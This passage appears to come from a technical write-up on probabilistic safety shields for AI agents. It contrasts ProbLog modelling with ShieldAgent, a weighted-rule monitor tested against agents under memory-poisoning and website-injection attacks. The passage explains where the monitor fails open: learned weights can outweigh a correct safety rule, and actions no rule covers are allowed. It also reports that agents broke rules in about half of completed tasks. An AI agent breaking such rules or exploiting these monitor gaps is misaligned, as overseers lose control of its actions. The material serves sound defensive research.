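With probability 0.08, the file contains a kind of data that the tool never recognises. Each run also has its own small chance of failure. A single run still fails with probability 0.1, but two runs both fail with probability about 0.08, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

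This solution requires someone to find the number 0.08 by running the tool repeatedly on the same files. With more than two facts, pairwise data is not enough to determine the risk. Suppose each of three runs fails with probability 0.1 and any two fail together with probability 0.05. The probability that all three fail could be 0.05, if all joint failures share one cause, or 0, if each pair has a separate cause. A valid ProbLog program can encode either case and fit the data. Praline would compute the range from 0 to 0.05, while a ProbLog user has to choose one program or run both.

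Shared causes also make inference harder, because they connect parts of the program that the compiler could otherwise treat separately. The compiler can branch on each shared cause, which at most doubles the size of the circuit each time. The circuit therefore stays manageable with a few shared causes, such as fog or a tool's blind spot, but twenty could make it a million times larger in the worst case.

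### Weighted rules

Another approach is to assume that some rules are wrong and give each rule a weight. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does this to check the actions of agents that use websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks, splits up vague ones and merges duplicates, and people can review the result. The system groups the rules by action and builds one circuit for each group. When an agent tries to delete data, the system consults only the circuit for deletion and spends no time on rules about purchases.

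ShieldAgent's rule weights are exponents, as in Markov logic and LP-MLN. Suppose a rule with weight 2 requires approval before a deletion, and no approval has been given. Deleting breaks the rule and gets a relative weight of 1, while not deleting gets e² ≈ 7.4, so their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. ShieldAgent allows an action if its probability minus the probability of not acting is at least a chosen threshold ε. The difference here is −0.76, so with ε = 0 ShieldAgent blocks the deletion.

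Chen and colleagues learn the weights from examples of safe and unsafe actions, because treating every extracted rule as absolute can block too many harmless actions. With learned weights, however, other rules can override a correct safety rule. If a rule with weight 3 favoured carrying out the user's request, ShieldAgent would allow the deletion. In a ProbLog shield, a crash rule that has probability 1 always brings the action's safety to 0 when its conditions hold. ShieldAgent also decides whether each condition, such as "the user has approved", is true or false before it computes anything, so its probabilities reflect uncertainty about the rules but not about the facts. Missing rules have the same effect as in ProbLog. If no rule mentions an action, both probabilities are 0.5, and with ε = 0 ShieldAgent allows the action.

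Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 records of agents under two kinds of attack, one on the agent's memory and one on the websites it visits.

| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Violated rules found | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question with all rules | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 1 | 6–7 |
| One question per rule | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 27–32 | 75–80 |
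| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 10–11 | 31–34 |

ShieldAgent spends most of its time establishing the facts, for which it plans a series of searches and checks with language models. The guardrail of Chatterji and colleagues took a similar 30 seconds per answer, and ProbLog probably needed only a few milliseconds of that. A smaller circuit would therefore save almost no time for agents like these.

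In a further test, ShieldAgent monitored an agent and gave it feedback after each step. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of successfully completed tasks in which the agent followed all the rules rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so it still broke a rule in almost half of them.
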